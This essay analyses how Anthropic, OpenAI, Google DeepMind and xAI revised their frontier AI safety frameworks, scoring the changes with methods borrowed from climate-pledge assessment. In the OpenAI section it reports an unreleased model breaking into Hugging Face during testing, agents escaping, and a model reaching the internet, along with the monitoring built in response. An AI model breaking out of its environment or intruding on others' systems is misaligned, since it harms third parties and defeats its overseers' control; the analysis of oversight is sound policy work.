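Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) named four levels of ability that called for stronger protection, two for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and two for AI that can do AI research. It grouped the matching safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 meant making a model robust to persistent attempts at misuse and protecting its weights from theft by most non-state attackers. If Anthropic could not show that a model was well below one of the ability levels, it had to treat the model as having reached it.

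Anthropic also set out what it would do if the ASL-3 safeguards were not ready in time. It could first use quicker measures that gave the same assurance. If none were good enough, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the weights were at risk, delete them. If a model still in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place.

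Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has no general rule of this kind. Anthropic now keeps one list of what it plans to do whatever its rivals do, and another of what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk of catastrophe low. It wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally". For AI that dramatically speeds up research, for example, it recommends that developers protect their models against theft by states. At that level, Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, log all critical development work and test its safeguards harder.

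In exchange, Anthropic took on new duties:

- It must publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. It calls them "not hard commitments" and will grade its own progress.
- Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report, which estimates the overall risk from its models and explains why the benefits justify it. The reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.
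- An outside reviewer must read a nearly complete version of a Risk Report and publish a commentary if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version has significant redactions. In version 3.0, "highly capable" meant able to compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one.

Anthropic also promised to delay its work in two situations that depend on what its competitors are doing.

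### Four more revisions by July

Anthropic revised the policy four more times in the next five months. As of September 2026, the latest version was *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July.

| Version | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (April) | The research threshold requires AI progress as a whole to double in pace | Looser, unless 3.0 already meant this |
| 3.2 (April) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand outside review of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers | Stricter |
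| 3.3 (May) | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Mixed |
| 3.4 (July) | The research threshold does not count AI tools that only offset a slowdown | Looser, unless earlier versions already meant this |
| 3.4 (July) | Complete Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees, no longer to all staff with regular clearance | Looser |
| 3.4 (July) | Anthropic must disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report | Stricter on paper |

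Version 3.2 gave a real power over Anthropic to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management that helps choose its board. According to Anthropic, its previous Risk Report already met the redaction rule, so that rule required nothing new.

The weapons threshold became broader in one way and narrower in another. In version 3.0 it covered weapons that could do damage "far beyond" Covid-19, and it now also covers weapons that could do comparable damage. But previously a model only had to help a team significantly, and now it has to replace the world-leading specialist the team would otherwise need. A scorer cannot tell whether the threshold is broader or narrower overall without knowing which models meet one definition but not the other.

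The changes to the research threshold may matter most, because the duty to get outside review and the promises to delay both depend on it. Readers had pointed out that the version 3.0 wording could mean either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic settled on the pace of progress, which is harder to double. Anthropic (2026) describes the version 3.1 edits on its version-history page as minor updates that did not significantly change the substance. The SBTi similarly labelled its change "non-substantive" when it lowered the minimum emissions cut for some companies.

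### The old text against the new

Comparing Brazil's pledges fairly meant restating the old one in the new definitions. The equivalent for Anthropic's policy is to compare what each version would require the company to do about the same hypothetical model, whatever its competitors did.

| A model that can… | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards, or withdraw the model | Keep ASL-3 protections | Same safeguards, no stopping rule |
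| do the same for radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 safeguards, or withdraw the model | No threshold | Looser |
| substantially help a state's weapons programme | ASL-4 safeguards expected, but not defined | ASL-3 protections for more uses, and advice to policymakers | Probably looser |
| do the job of an entry-level AI researcher | ASL-3 security and a written case that the risks are acceptable | Describe the risks in Risk Reports | Looser |
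| dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 security | Roadmap goals and outside review | Looser on security, with review added |

Version 3.0 is weaker in most rows of this comparison and its safeguards are stronger in none, although it adds reporting and review. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the AI governance institute GovAI, Williams and Freund also conclude that the security commitments are weaker. They stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. The weakening concerns what it would do for more capable models.

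The method cannot score the third row because Anthropic had never defined the ASL-4 safeguards it expected to need, so nobody can measure what it gave up. Similarly, nobody can yet convert China's 2035 target into tonnes because the level at which its emissions will peak is unknown.

The fourth row matters most in practice. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level. But Anthropic added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Under the old rule, being unable to rule it out would have been enough to trigger the safeguards. Anthropic therefore removed the threshold when it was close to applying. (In fairness, it had already promised to write reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models, and it published one that day.)

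Brazil's record is also a reason to compare version 3.0 with the strictest earlier version as well as with the one just before it. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. In May 2025, the month it first put ASL-3 into practice, it dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Both changes were small, and Anthropic gave reasons for them, but a scorer who started from version 2.2 would treat the looser rules as the original ones.

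### Conditional and unconditional promises

Mexico offered one cut on its own and a larger one if other countries helped. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old promises, which look unconditional, had an "escape clause" in a footnote. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, a year later, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

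Taken literally, the clause made all the old safeguards conditional. Version 3.0 has some unconditional ones, such as keeping the ASL-3 protections whatever competitors do, so the unconditional part of the policy became slightly stronger.

The conditional part became much weaker because strong safeguards no longer apply by default. They used to apply unless a competitor's behaviour released Anthropic from them, but now they apply only if competitors' behaviour triggers them. The table shows what happens if Anthropic lacks strong enough safeguards for a new model.

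| Situation | With the old clause | Under version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads | Stop | Delay, but only for highly capable models and while the lead lasts |
| All relevant competitors have strong safeguards | Stop | Match them or delay, but only for highly capable models |
| A competitor is passing the threshold without equivalent safeguards | May continue | May continue |
| Nobody can tell what competitors are doing | Stop | May continue |

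The last situation is probably the most common, since developers keep much of their security and unreleased work secret. Under version 3.0, Anthropic has to delay only if there is "clear evidence" that no competitor is close, or "strong evidence" that all of them are safe. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to decide and will have to use its judgement, which makes it the judge of its own conditions, whereas Mexico's conditions had no judge.

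In version 3.1 Anthropic added that it may also pause in other cases, and in version 3.4 it wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" in those cases. This commitment has no trigger, so a scorer cannot tell when Anthropic has broken it.

### What Anthropic would do anyway

Climate scorers also compare a pledge with the emissions that current policies would produce. Nobody publishes a projection of what an AI company would do without its safety framework, so the comparison has to rely on Anthropic's past conduct.

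By that standard, several promises in version 3.0 require little. Anthropic had been running ASL-3 protections for nine months when it promised to keep them. On 2 April, 37 days after the new policy took effect, it reported that it had met two Roadmap goals, which suggests that much of the work was already under way. It replaced one of them, launching the ambitious security projects, with more detailed goals. The outside reviews did not apply to any model that Anthropic had at the time.

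The Risk Reports are harder to judge. Williams and Freund find them broadly consistent with what a California law and the EU's code of practice already expect from developers. They also credit the reports with explaining why Anthropic decided to go ahead, including for internal models, which no other leading developer did in a structured way. So part of this duty goes beyond what Anthropic would have had to do anyway, though a scorer would have to compare the reports with the legal filings to say how much.

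The old promise to stop did better on this test, but Williams and Freund already thought that Anthropic was unlikely to pause in practice. If they are right, the promise did better because it was far stricter than the company's likely conduct, just as Canada's 2030 pledge is far tighter than its policies. The rewrite then brought the promise closer to what Anthropic would do, so it became less ambitious but more credible. Scoring ambition and delivery separately would show both effects.

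The climate rules penalise Anthropic, like India, for acting early. A company that promised ASL-3 protections before building them would look more ambitious than one that built them and then promised not to remove them. The second promise still has some value because cutting back the protections later would be a visible breach.

### Zhu's count of 86 changes

These comparisons all depend on someone choosing which commitments to examine. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) avoids this by counting all of them. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version he could retrieve of the twelve published safety frameworks, along with the companies' own accounts of each revision. He traced twelve revisions by seven companies.

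Zhu compares the old and new texts one commitment at a time, counting statements that range from "must" to "may". He records whether the company retained, strengthened, weakened or removed each old commitment, or moved it to a companion document or a non-binding section. He then lists commitments that have no predecessor in the old text. A change is material if it alters a commitment's scope, trigger, actor, strength, disclosure or consequence. If a change strengthens a commitment in one respect and weakens it in another, he counts the commitment as weakened.

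By this count, version 2.2 had 69 commitments. In version 3.0, Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56 of them, strengthened 4 and left 9 materially unchanged. It also added 26, for a total of 86 material changes. The share of changes that weakened the policy depends on whether the total includes those additions.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Share without additions | Share with additions |
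|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 (2024) | 47 | 82% of 57 | 59% of 79 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 (2026) | 56 | 93% of 60 | 65% of 86 |
| All twelve revisions | 230 | 75% of 306 | 48% of 479 |

(The rows of Zhu's own table add up to 307 and 480, but the rounded shares are the same.)

The last row supports two opposite conclusions. Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, but once additions are counted, fewer than half of all material changes were weakenings. Zhu reports the 75% and mentions the 173 additions separately. That is the right choice for judging progression, which concerns what happened to the earlier promise. A company should not be able to offset 56 weakening changes by adding many new duties.

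But leaving out the additions would ignore the Risk Reports, which Anthropic presents as the main compensation for what it dropped. The additions need their own score, based on what each one requires. Some, such as the Roadmap's goals, are weak because Anthropic does not bind itself to meet them. A coder could also count one change twice, for example by recording both a removal and an addition if Anthropic replaced a duty to prove safety with a duty to report on risk.

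The pooled share also depends on which companies are included. Meta's 2026 revision accounts for 57 of the 173 additions, and without Meta the 48% rises to 55%. The 75% is steadier, and Zhu found that it stays between 67% and 78% whichever company he leaves out.

A more serious weakness of the count is that it weighs every commitment equally. In 2024, 82% of Anthropic's changes to existing commitments weakened them, but it kept its promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In 2026 it dropped that promise, and the share rose only to 93%, although the second revision was plainly the larger retreat. Counting BP's aims would understate its retreat in the same way. Climate scorers can fix this by converting everything to tonnes of emissions, but nobody has an equivalent unit for safety commitments.

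### Changes that Anthropic did not point out

Zhu mainly examines whether a reader of the company's own account would have learned about each change. For version 3.0, 58 of the 86 material changes fail a strict test, which requires the account to identify the commitment or its type and the direction of the change. Anthropic's account did not mention 27 of them even in general terms. These 27 include the end of its promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards, and the move of its security-audit commitments to a separate compliance document.

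Across the eight traced revisions for which companies published an account, 64% of material changes fail the strict test and 30% go unmentioned. Weakened commitments fail it more often (70%) than strengthened ones (52%). Zhu does not infer any intent to hide the weakened commitments, since the people who write these accounts may care most about what is new.

Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison for each of the four revisions since version 3.0, but not for version 3.0 itself. The policy commits the company to recording the differences from the previous version in its change log. The log's two-sentence entry for version 3.0 describes it as "a comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers to a blog post.

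The marked-up comparisons do help. Zhu also traced version 3.1, which is not included in the pooled figures, and found five material changes among 61 commitments. The marked-up text showed all five, while Anthropic's written summaries alone left two unclear or unmentioned.

### How far to trust the count

Zhu was the only human coder. He also wrote the coding rules, settled the disputed cases and had a hypothesis about the result. A Claude model did the first round of coding and Claude models checked it, so Anthropic's software helped to score Anthropic's own policy. Zhu discloses all of this and has published the material another coder would need.

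Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty items from across the revisions. Their agreement with Zhu was 0.92 on the direction of changes, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 0.6 on whether the company had announced a change, which is below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. They also found somewhat less weakening in the sample, 77–78% against Zhu's 85%. Models from one family may share the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent people would be. The high share of weakened commitments gives no obvious sign that the models were biased towards Anthropic.

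Errors of that size would not change the verdict on version 3.0. Weakened commitments would remain the majority unless coders reclassified 26 of the 56 as strengthened. If the additions are counted, reclassifying 13 would be enough. The figures for unannounced changes are less certain.

### The case for the rewrite and the replies

In the post that accompanied version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) argued that the old policy had partly worked, because it had pushed the company to build better filters for dangerous content, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. It also said that tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that a single company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. On the last point, it cited the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the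 most capable states "currently not possible". Anthropic rejected the option of defining the higher safeguards loosely enough to make compliance easy, as contrary to the policy's spirit.

Unclear tests are a weaker reason than the others for dropping the stopping rule. The old policy already required Anthropic to assume the worst when in doubt, and Anthropic reports that it did so. By its own account, the doubt mainly weakened its case for action by other companies and governments.

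Anthropic's central argument is that a company that stops alone lets less careful developers take the lead. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has also defended the change, and Williams and Freund quote him as saying that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real, but reply that Anthropic's own logic implies it should be pushing harder for regulation. They also argue that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have moved others to act, while a Risk Report that admits high risk and justifies going ahead will not.

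The defenders also argue that the old rule discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. That is plausible, but the rewrite reduces this incentive without removing it. The remaining promises to delay still depend on a threshold that Anthropic declares for itself, and it has redefined that threshold twice since February.

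Williams and Freund's strongest point in favour of the rewrite is that a promise the company would not keep is worth little. Anthropic could have kept the rule and paused, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly, and they prefer the last. Their first reaction to the rewrite was negative, but they became more positive as they studied it. They were less worried than other critics, partly because they had never expected a pause and partly because the escape clause had always made the promise conditional.

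Other critics answer that Anthropic let people believe the promise was binding. Williams and Freund agree that it gave this impression and failed to correct it. Anthropic therefore either abandoned a firm promise or made a smaller retreat after getting credit for a stronger promise than it had made. Either way, the old promise had some value while it was in place, because releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have meant publicly breaking it.

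Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund also worry that these companies could now cite the rewrite as a reason to loosen their own rules on stopping, without adopting anything like the Risk Reports.

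## OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI: three other kinds of revision

OpenAI loosened parts of its safety framework in April 2025, and xAI and Google DeepMind loosened parts of theirs later that year. Anthropic rewrote its own after that.

Outsiders have compared the old and new texts in two ways. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% to 34%. xAI and Google DeepMind published new versions during the study, so the team could compare the old and new wording and note which scores changed. Zhu counted every commitment in the same revisions and in OpenAI's.

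| Revision | Commitments in the old text | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Beta to version 2 | 41 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 33 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 39 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 42 | 17 | 10 | 7 |

Every change in Stelling and colleagues' two comparisons lowered a score, so readers who saw only those comparisons would miss the 17 commitments that Google DeepMind and xAI strengthened in the same revisions. The comparisons are more useful for showing what a particular change did than for judging a whole revision.

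### OpenAI's clause about other developers

The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was OpenAI's first safety framework. Its replacement, version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), ties safeguards to the High and Critical capability levels.

Version 2 also contains a way to lower those safeguards. If another developer produces a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it could adjust what it requires of itself in that area. It sets three conditions:

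- The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge it.
- OpenAI's safeguards must stay more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

Under Mexico's conditional pledge, help from others could only increase its 22% cut, whereas OpenAI's condition can only weaken its commitments. An equivalent pledge from Mexico would have promised a 36% cut but let it fall back to anything slightly better than the worst-performing country.

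The climate rule is to score the unconditional and conditional parts of a pledge separately. OpenAI's unconditional promise is to stay more protective than the least careful developer with a comparable system, and its conditional promise is the full safeguards. Zhu records the clause as a weakening, so the direction of the change is clear, but the rule can't measure its size because the unconditional minimum depends on how weak another developer's safeguards are. If a rival's safeguards stopped 40% of attempts at misuse, safeguards that stopped 45% would meet the third condition. They might also meet the first condition, since a second poorly protected model adds less risk once one is already available.

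Stelling and colleagues point out that clauses like this one link companies' standards, so if one company weakens its standards, the baseline drops for the others. They attribute the counterargument to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which argues that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

The clause is easier to track than most escape clauses because OpenAI must announce any adjustment. But when its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, one of the four things it weighs is the baseline risk from other companies' models. None of the three conditions applies to that judgement, so a lower standard at another company could influence a release decision without any announcement.

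### Other changes in version 2

OpenAI included a change log with twelve items. In one, it describes the clause as a way to "clarify our focus on marginal risk". In others, it says that it no longer tracks persuasion under the framework and has moved nuclear and radiological risks to a research category, which has no thresholds. These changes are similar to dropping scope 3 from a company's climate target, in that the remaining promise may be as strict as before but covers less.

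Zhu found that the change log omits two changes. In the Beta version, OpenAI committed to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. In Version 2, it promises outside evaluation only if it decides that a release warrants it, and only "when available and feasible". The other change is a footnote saying that models distilled or fine-tuned from one below the High level will ordinarily need no extra safety measures.

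OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced the revision and promised a sharper focus and "stronger requirements" for reducing risk. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* partly agreed, calling the new version "clearly better" but also underspecified and "totally inadequate". This assessment and Zhu's count of 30 weakened commitments and 2 strengthened ones seem to conflict because they measure different things. AI Lab Watch liked the clearer structure and the attention to misaligned models that OpenAI uses internally, a topic the Beta version had covered in one sentence. It also complained that the sections on safeguards did not say how much assurance the safeguards had to provide, which made the framework not much of a commitment.

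A better-designed framework can still bind the company that wrote it less. Zhu's count is the relevant one for judging progression, though it weights the footnote on distilled models the same as the clause on competitors.

### The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework again. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI gave two main reasons. Its forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and during testing another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said the framework, most of which dated from 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building.

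The changes that followed were mostly to what OpenAI does:

- It made monitoring mandatory when it uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model. Classifiers read signals inside the model as it produces each piece of text, and should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Constantin puts the cost at roughly 20% of compute.
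- It paused some training and held back its largest planned run. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* adds that many Astra-related workloads also stopped until they could meet a tougher security standard.
- By late October it was monitoring all its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.
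- In November it let four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, begin assessments inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes this as a pilot.

These are substantial changes. The model that broke into Hugging Face had no such monitoring because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company had underestimated it. OpenAI later replayed the incident with the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. A replay is a fairly easy test, since OpenAI already knew what had happened. A live incident in September is better evidence, because the system flagged a model in training within 15 minutes after it reached the internet through a configuration error.

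Zhu's collection, which he was still coding in September 2026, contains only the Beta version and version 2 of OpenAI's framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring from training to release, but it is unclear whether OpenAI had published a rewritten framework by then. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached that level, and linked to the 2025 version of the framework.

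The climate rules handle this case well, because OpenAI is like a government that passes stricter laws before it renews its pledge. A scorer would record the practice as stricter and the pledge as unchanged, and would note that OpenAI appears to have missed its own expected date for an update. The old pledge did require OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified suitable safeguards, and the August pauses at least partly met that requirement. It is harder to judge how strict those safeguards had to be, because version 2 never defined them, just as Anthropic never defined its ASL-4 safeguards.

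When the new text appears, a scorer who compares it only with current practice may find that it requires nothing new. The monitoring would then get no credit in either record, the same problem that arose when India built clean power early.

The new text may also come with less explanation than the law seems to require. In California, large developers must publish a justification within thirty days of a material change to their framework. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as the framework the law refers to. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and says it includes practices beyond the legal requirements. If the duty covers only the designated document, OpenAI could loosen those extra practices without publishing a justification.

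### Google DeepMind and the missing base period

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It changed the definition of one of them, which concerns AI that speeds up AI research, between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. Zhu gives both wordings. In version 2.0, a model reached the level if it "can or has been used" to accelerate development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0 requires that the model "has been used" in this way and that progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

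Google DeepMind therefore removed the size of the acceleration, the period to measure it from, and the word "can".

The second of these resembles a changed base year. Suppose AI progress ran at 10 points a year on some index from 2020 to 2024 and at 15 points in 2025. Under the old wording, doubling always meant 20 points a year. Under the new wording, a reader who takes "historical" to mean the latest full year would put a doubling at 30 points. A reader who takes it to mean the average since 2012, say 7 points a year, would put it at only 14. The text leaves unclear whether the new threshold is looser or stricter than the old one.

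In Brazil's case, scorers could restate the old pledge because the government had published its new base-year figure. Google DeepMind supplied no figure to restate anything with, so its threshold is closer to China's promise to cut emissions from an unspecified peak. The rule gives no clear answer on whether the bar moved up or down. It does show that outsiders can no longer check the bar, which is a loss in itself. (The loss is a little smaller than it looks, because "e.g." made the doubling only an example. The 2020–2024 period was not an example.)

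Dropping "can" is easier to score, because it is a weakening under any reading of "historical". Under the old wording, a model that could double the pace of research would reach the level even if nobody had used it that way. Now the acceleration must already have happened, so the safeguards could arrive too late.

Google DeepMind might reply that nobody can measure the rate of AI progress precisely enough for a fixed reference point to mean much. Stelling and colleagues accept that some changes may correct poorly calibrated commitments. Yet other developers still use fixed reference points. Anthropic's version 3.0 measures acceleration against progress in 2018–2024. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement compares the time a new generation of models takes with the time equivalent progress took in 2024. Its High level for biological weapons compares a model's help with the tools available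 in 2021.

A fixed reference point matters most when the baseline would otherwise change without anyone revising it. According to Stelling and colleagues, Google DeepMind assesses its capability levels relative to "widely available" models, which improve every year. A model that would have counted as dangerous compared with 2021 tools may not count as dangerous compared with those available in 2027. The climate equivalent is a business-as-usual baseline that rises whenever other countries emit more.

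The research threshold was one of several places where version 3.0 became less specific. Stelling and colleagues list these others:

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after release | Names the kinds of evidence to use | "post-market monitoring" |
| Safety cases (written arguments that a model is safe enough) | "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
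| Cyberattack thresholds | Two, with quantitative benchmarks | One shared definition |
| Oversight bodies | Three named councils | "appropriate governance function" |
| Competitors' risk | No provision | Can help to justify a release |

The last row resembles OpenAI's clause, but Stelling and colleagues report no conditions like OpenAI's three. They also say that Google DeepMind did not specify how it would weigh the risk. Applying the scoring rule for conditional pledges to this row leads to the same verdict as for OpenAI's clause, with more confidence.

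Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. By Zhu's strict test, the announcement identified none of the 17 weakened commitments.

### Version 3.1 went the other way

Google DeepMind's next revision, version 3.1, strengthened 10 commitments, weakened 6 and added 11. It is one of only three of the 12 revisions Zhu examined in which weakenings were not the majority. It also came with the most complete of the eight accounts of changes that Zhu could test, a six-item list that identified 14 of the 27 material changes. The list clearly identified 8 of the 10 strengthened commitments but none of the 6 weakened ones.

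Version 3.1 is stronger than version 3.0 by count, but it may only have restored what version 3.0 took away, as Brazil's later pledges did. Zhu recorded 23 weakenings and 17 strengthenings across the two revisions. Subtracting one total from the other wouldn't give the overall change, because Google DeepMind may have weakened a commitment in version 3.0 and restored it in version 3.1. The totals also don't show whether the doubling or the 2020–2024 period came back. Comparing versions 2.0 and 3.1 directly would show whether version 3.1 only restored earlier commitments, and Zhu has released the coding sheets needed to do this.

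### xAI and the outside testers

xAI published a draft risk management framework in February 2025 and a new version on 20 August. According to Stelling and colleagues, the February text committed the company to having external red teams, outside specialists who try to defeat a model's protections, test its safeguards. They found no such commitment in August. The closest sentence says that xAI "may also provide" vetted outside teams or government agencies with unredacted versions of its publications. Letting outsiders read a full report is much less than letting them attack the safeguards it describes.

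The August text also replaced "would" with "may" in many places. Under the February text, xAI would notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but under the August text it "may notify" them. Stelling and colleagues lowered xAI's scores for external verification, external audits, escalation and information sharing. xAI now scores 10% on external audits, compared with 90% for G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates.

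xAI published no explanation. Zhu looked for a change log, announcement or statement for each of xAI's four revisions and found none. That puts the testing commitment in the same position as the 320 corporate emissions targets that disappeared around 2020. A reader of the August document would see no gap, and could learn about the old promise only by finding the February text. Even BP, when it dropped its production aim, retired its earlier targets in a footnote.

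Under the rule for vanished targets, a scorer keeps the old commitment on record, dates the change to August 2025 and marks it as a weakening. Zhu traced the commitment to another sentence in the August text, so he did not class it as removed. He also classed it as weakened, because the new wording dropped the outside party.

xAI's best defence is that the February text was a draft, like the one in which the SBTi proposed hourly matching. But the SBTi had an earlier standard in force, and companies could compare the final text with that. xAI had no earlier framework, so the draft was its only public promise. It makes sense to compare the August version with it and to state that it was a draft.

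Stelling and colleagues argue that without change logs and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening. That seems right about whether a change is legitimate, but not about whether it makes a framework weaker or stronger. They could see from the two texts alone that xAI had dropped outside testing, and a good reason would not have changed that. An explanation would help readers judge whether xAI was right to drop it. The missing explanation is a separate fault, which belongs in a score for openness.

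xAI's later revisions follow a similar pattern. Its December 2025 version accepted a model for release only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. In June 2026 xAI replaced that number with general criteria for acceptable risk, so it lost a measurable threshold much as Google DeepMind had. Zhu counted 44 material changes in the June revision, 24 of them weakenings, and again found no account from the company. By then California's duty to publish a justification had been in force for six months, though Zhu's finding does not establish that xAI broke the law.

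## Where the comparison with climate pledges breaks down

The climate rules showed whether most of the changes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI made to their safety frameworks were stronger or weaker, but seldom by how much. This is partly because the frameworks are vaguely worded, which the companies could fix. Other obstacles would remain no matter how precisely the companies wrote, because AI risk does not behave like carbon dioxide.

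### Adding up commitments without a unit

If a country weakens its methane rules and tightens its coal rules, a scorer can reach one verdict by converting both changes into tonnes of CO2 equivalent. The conversion involves some judgement, but when the Climate Action Tracker changed its conversion factor, Mexico's limit moved by less than 1%. Better science can also narrow disagreements over the conversion.

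A rule on halting development and a duty to report incidents have no common unit. Scorers of AI commitments use percentages instead, which look like a unit but depend on how much weight the scorer gives each commitment. Suppose a scorer grades four parts of a developer's framework from 0 to 100. If the developer then greatly weakens its halting rule and slightly improves the other three parts, its overall score can rise or fall depending on the weights.

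| Part of the framework | Old grade | New grade |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on halting | 75 | 25 |
| Outside audits | 25 | 50 |
| Incident reporting | 25 | 50 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 25 | 50 |
| Average with equal weights | 37.5 | 43.75 |
| Average if the halting rule counts for half | 50 | 37.5 |

The framework improved by about 6 points with equal weights but got worse by 12.5 points if the halting rule counts for half, and no measurement could show which weighting is right.

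Stelling and colleagues weighted their 65 criteria by how important they judged each to be, and published the weights so a reader who disagrees can recalculate the scores. They gave their four groups of criteria equal weight, so a company's governance arrangements count as much as its safeguards.

Sixteen companies signed eight commitments that the White House negotiated from 2023, but the wording gave no way to decide whether a company had done enough. To score the companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. The average score was 53%, with Apple lowest at 13% and OpenAI highest at 83%.

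A yes-or-no question can't separate a thorough programme from a token one, as the researchers acknowledge. A "no" may also mean only that the company published nothing. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on protecting model weights, but companies have good reasons to keep those protections secret, and some of the signatories hardly develop models.

They recommend that each commitment state its goal and the evidence that would show the company had met it. That would help a scorer measure how far a single commitment had moved. For example, anyone could have seen a change in xAI's old limit on dishonesty from 50% to 60%. But the recommendation would not help a scorer combine that change with the loss of outside testing in a single score.

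The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) also starts from the need for a measurable unit, and proposes permits for computing power, weighted by risk. Regulators can count computing power more easily than they can judge safeguards. But a permit would limit only how much computing power a developer uses, so a developer could comply while dropping its outside testers. Somebody would also have to choose the risk weights, which would reopen the argument about weighting.

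Even without a unit of measurement, a scorer can call one version of a framework stronger if it is at least as strict on every commitment and stricter on at least one. Few revisions meet this test. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 fails it because it weakened six commitments, although it strengthened more than it weakened.

### Looking for an outside benchmark

A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount wherever it comes from. Modellers can therefore work back from a temperature goal to a total for global emissions, and governments can argue about how to divide it.

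AI has no agreed goal to work back from. No treaty says how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable, and all twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders can verify. Developers' efforts also do not add up the way emissions cuts do. Extra cuts in Norway offset extra emissions in Canada, but if one developer lets thieves take a model that can help build a weapon, extra care by its rivals does not make up for it. So it is hard to say what a developer's "fair share" of safety would mean.

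The 65 criteria are the nearest thing to an external benchmark that exists. They come from outside the companies and apply equally to all of them, and Stelling and colleagues intend to keep the method fixed so that they can compare successive versions of a framework. (Their organisation, SaferAI, scored companies in 2024 on all their public documents and now scores only the frameworks, so the comparable series starts with the new edition.)

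The criteria mostly test whether a framework contains a commitment, rather than whether the commitment is strict enough. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a company that scores well for defining its capability thresholds but sets them too high to catch a dangerous model before release. Comparing a country's target with a climate pathway would reveal the same problem, because a lax target fails however detailed and transparent it is.

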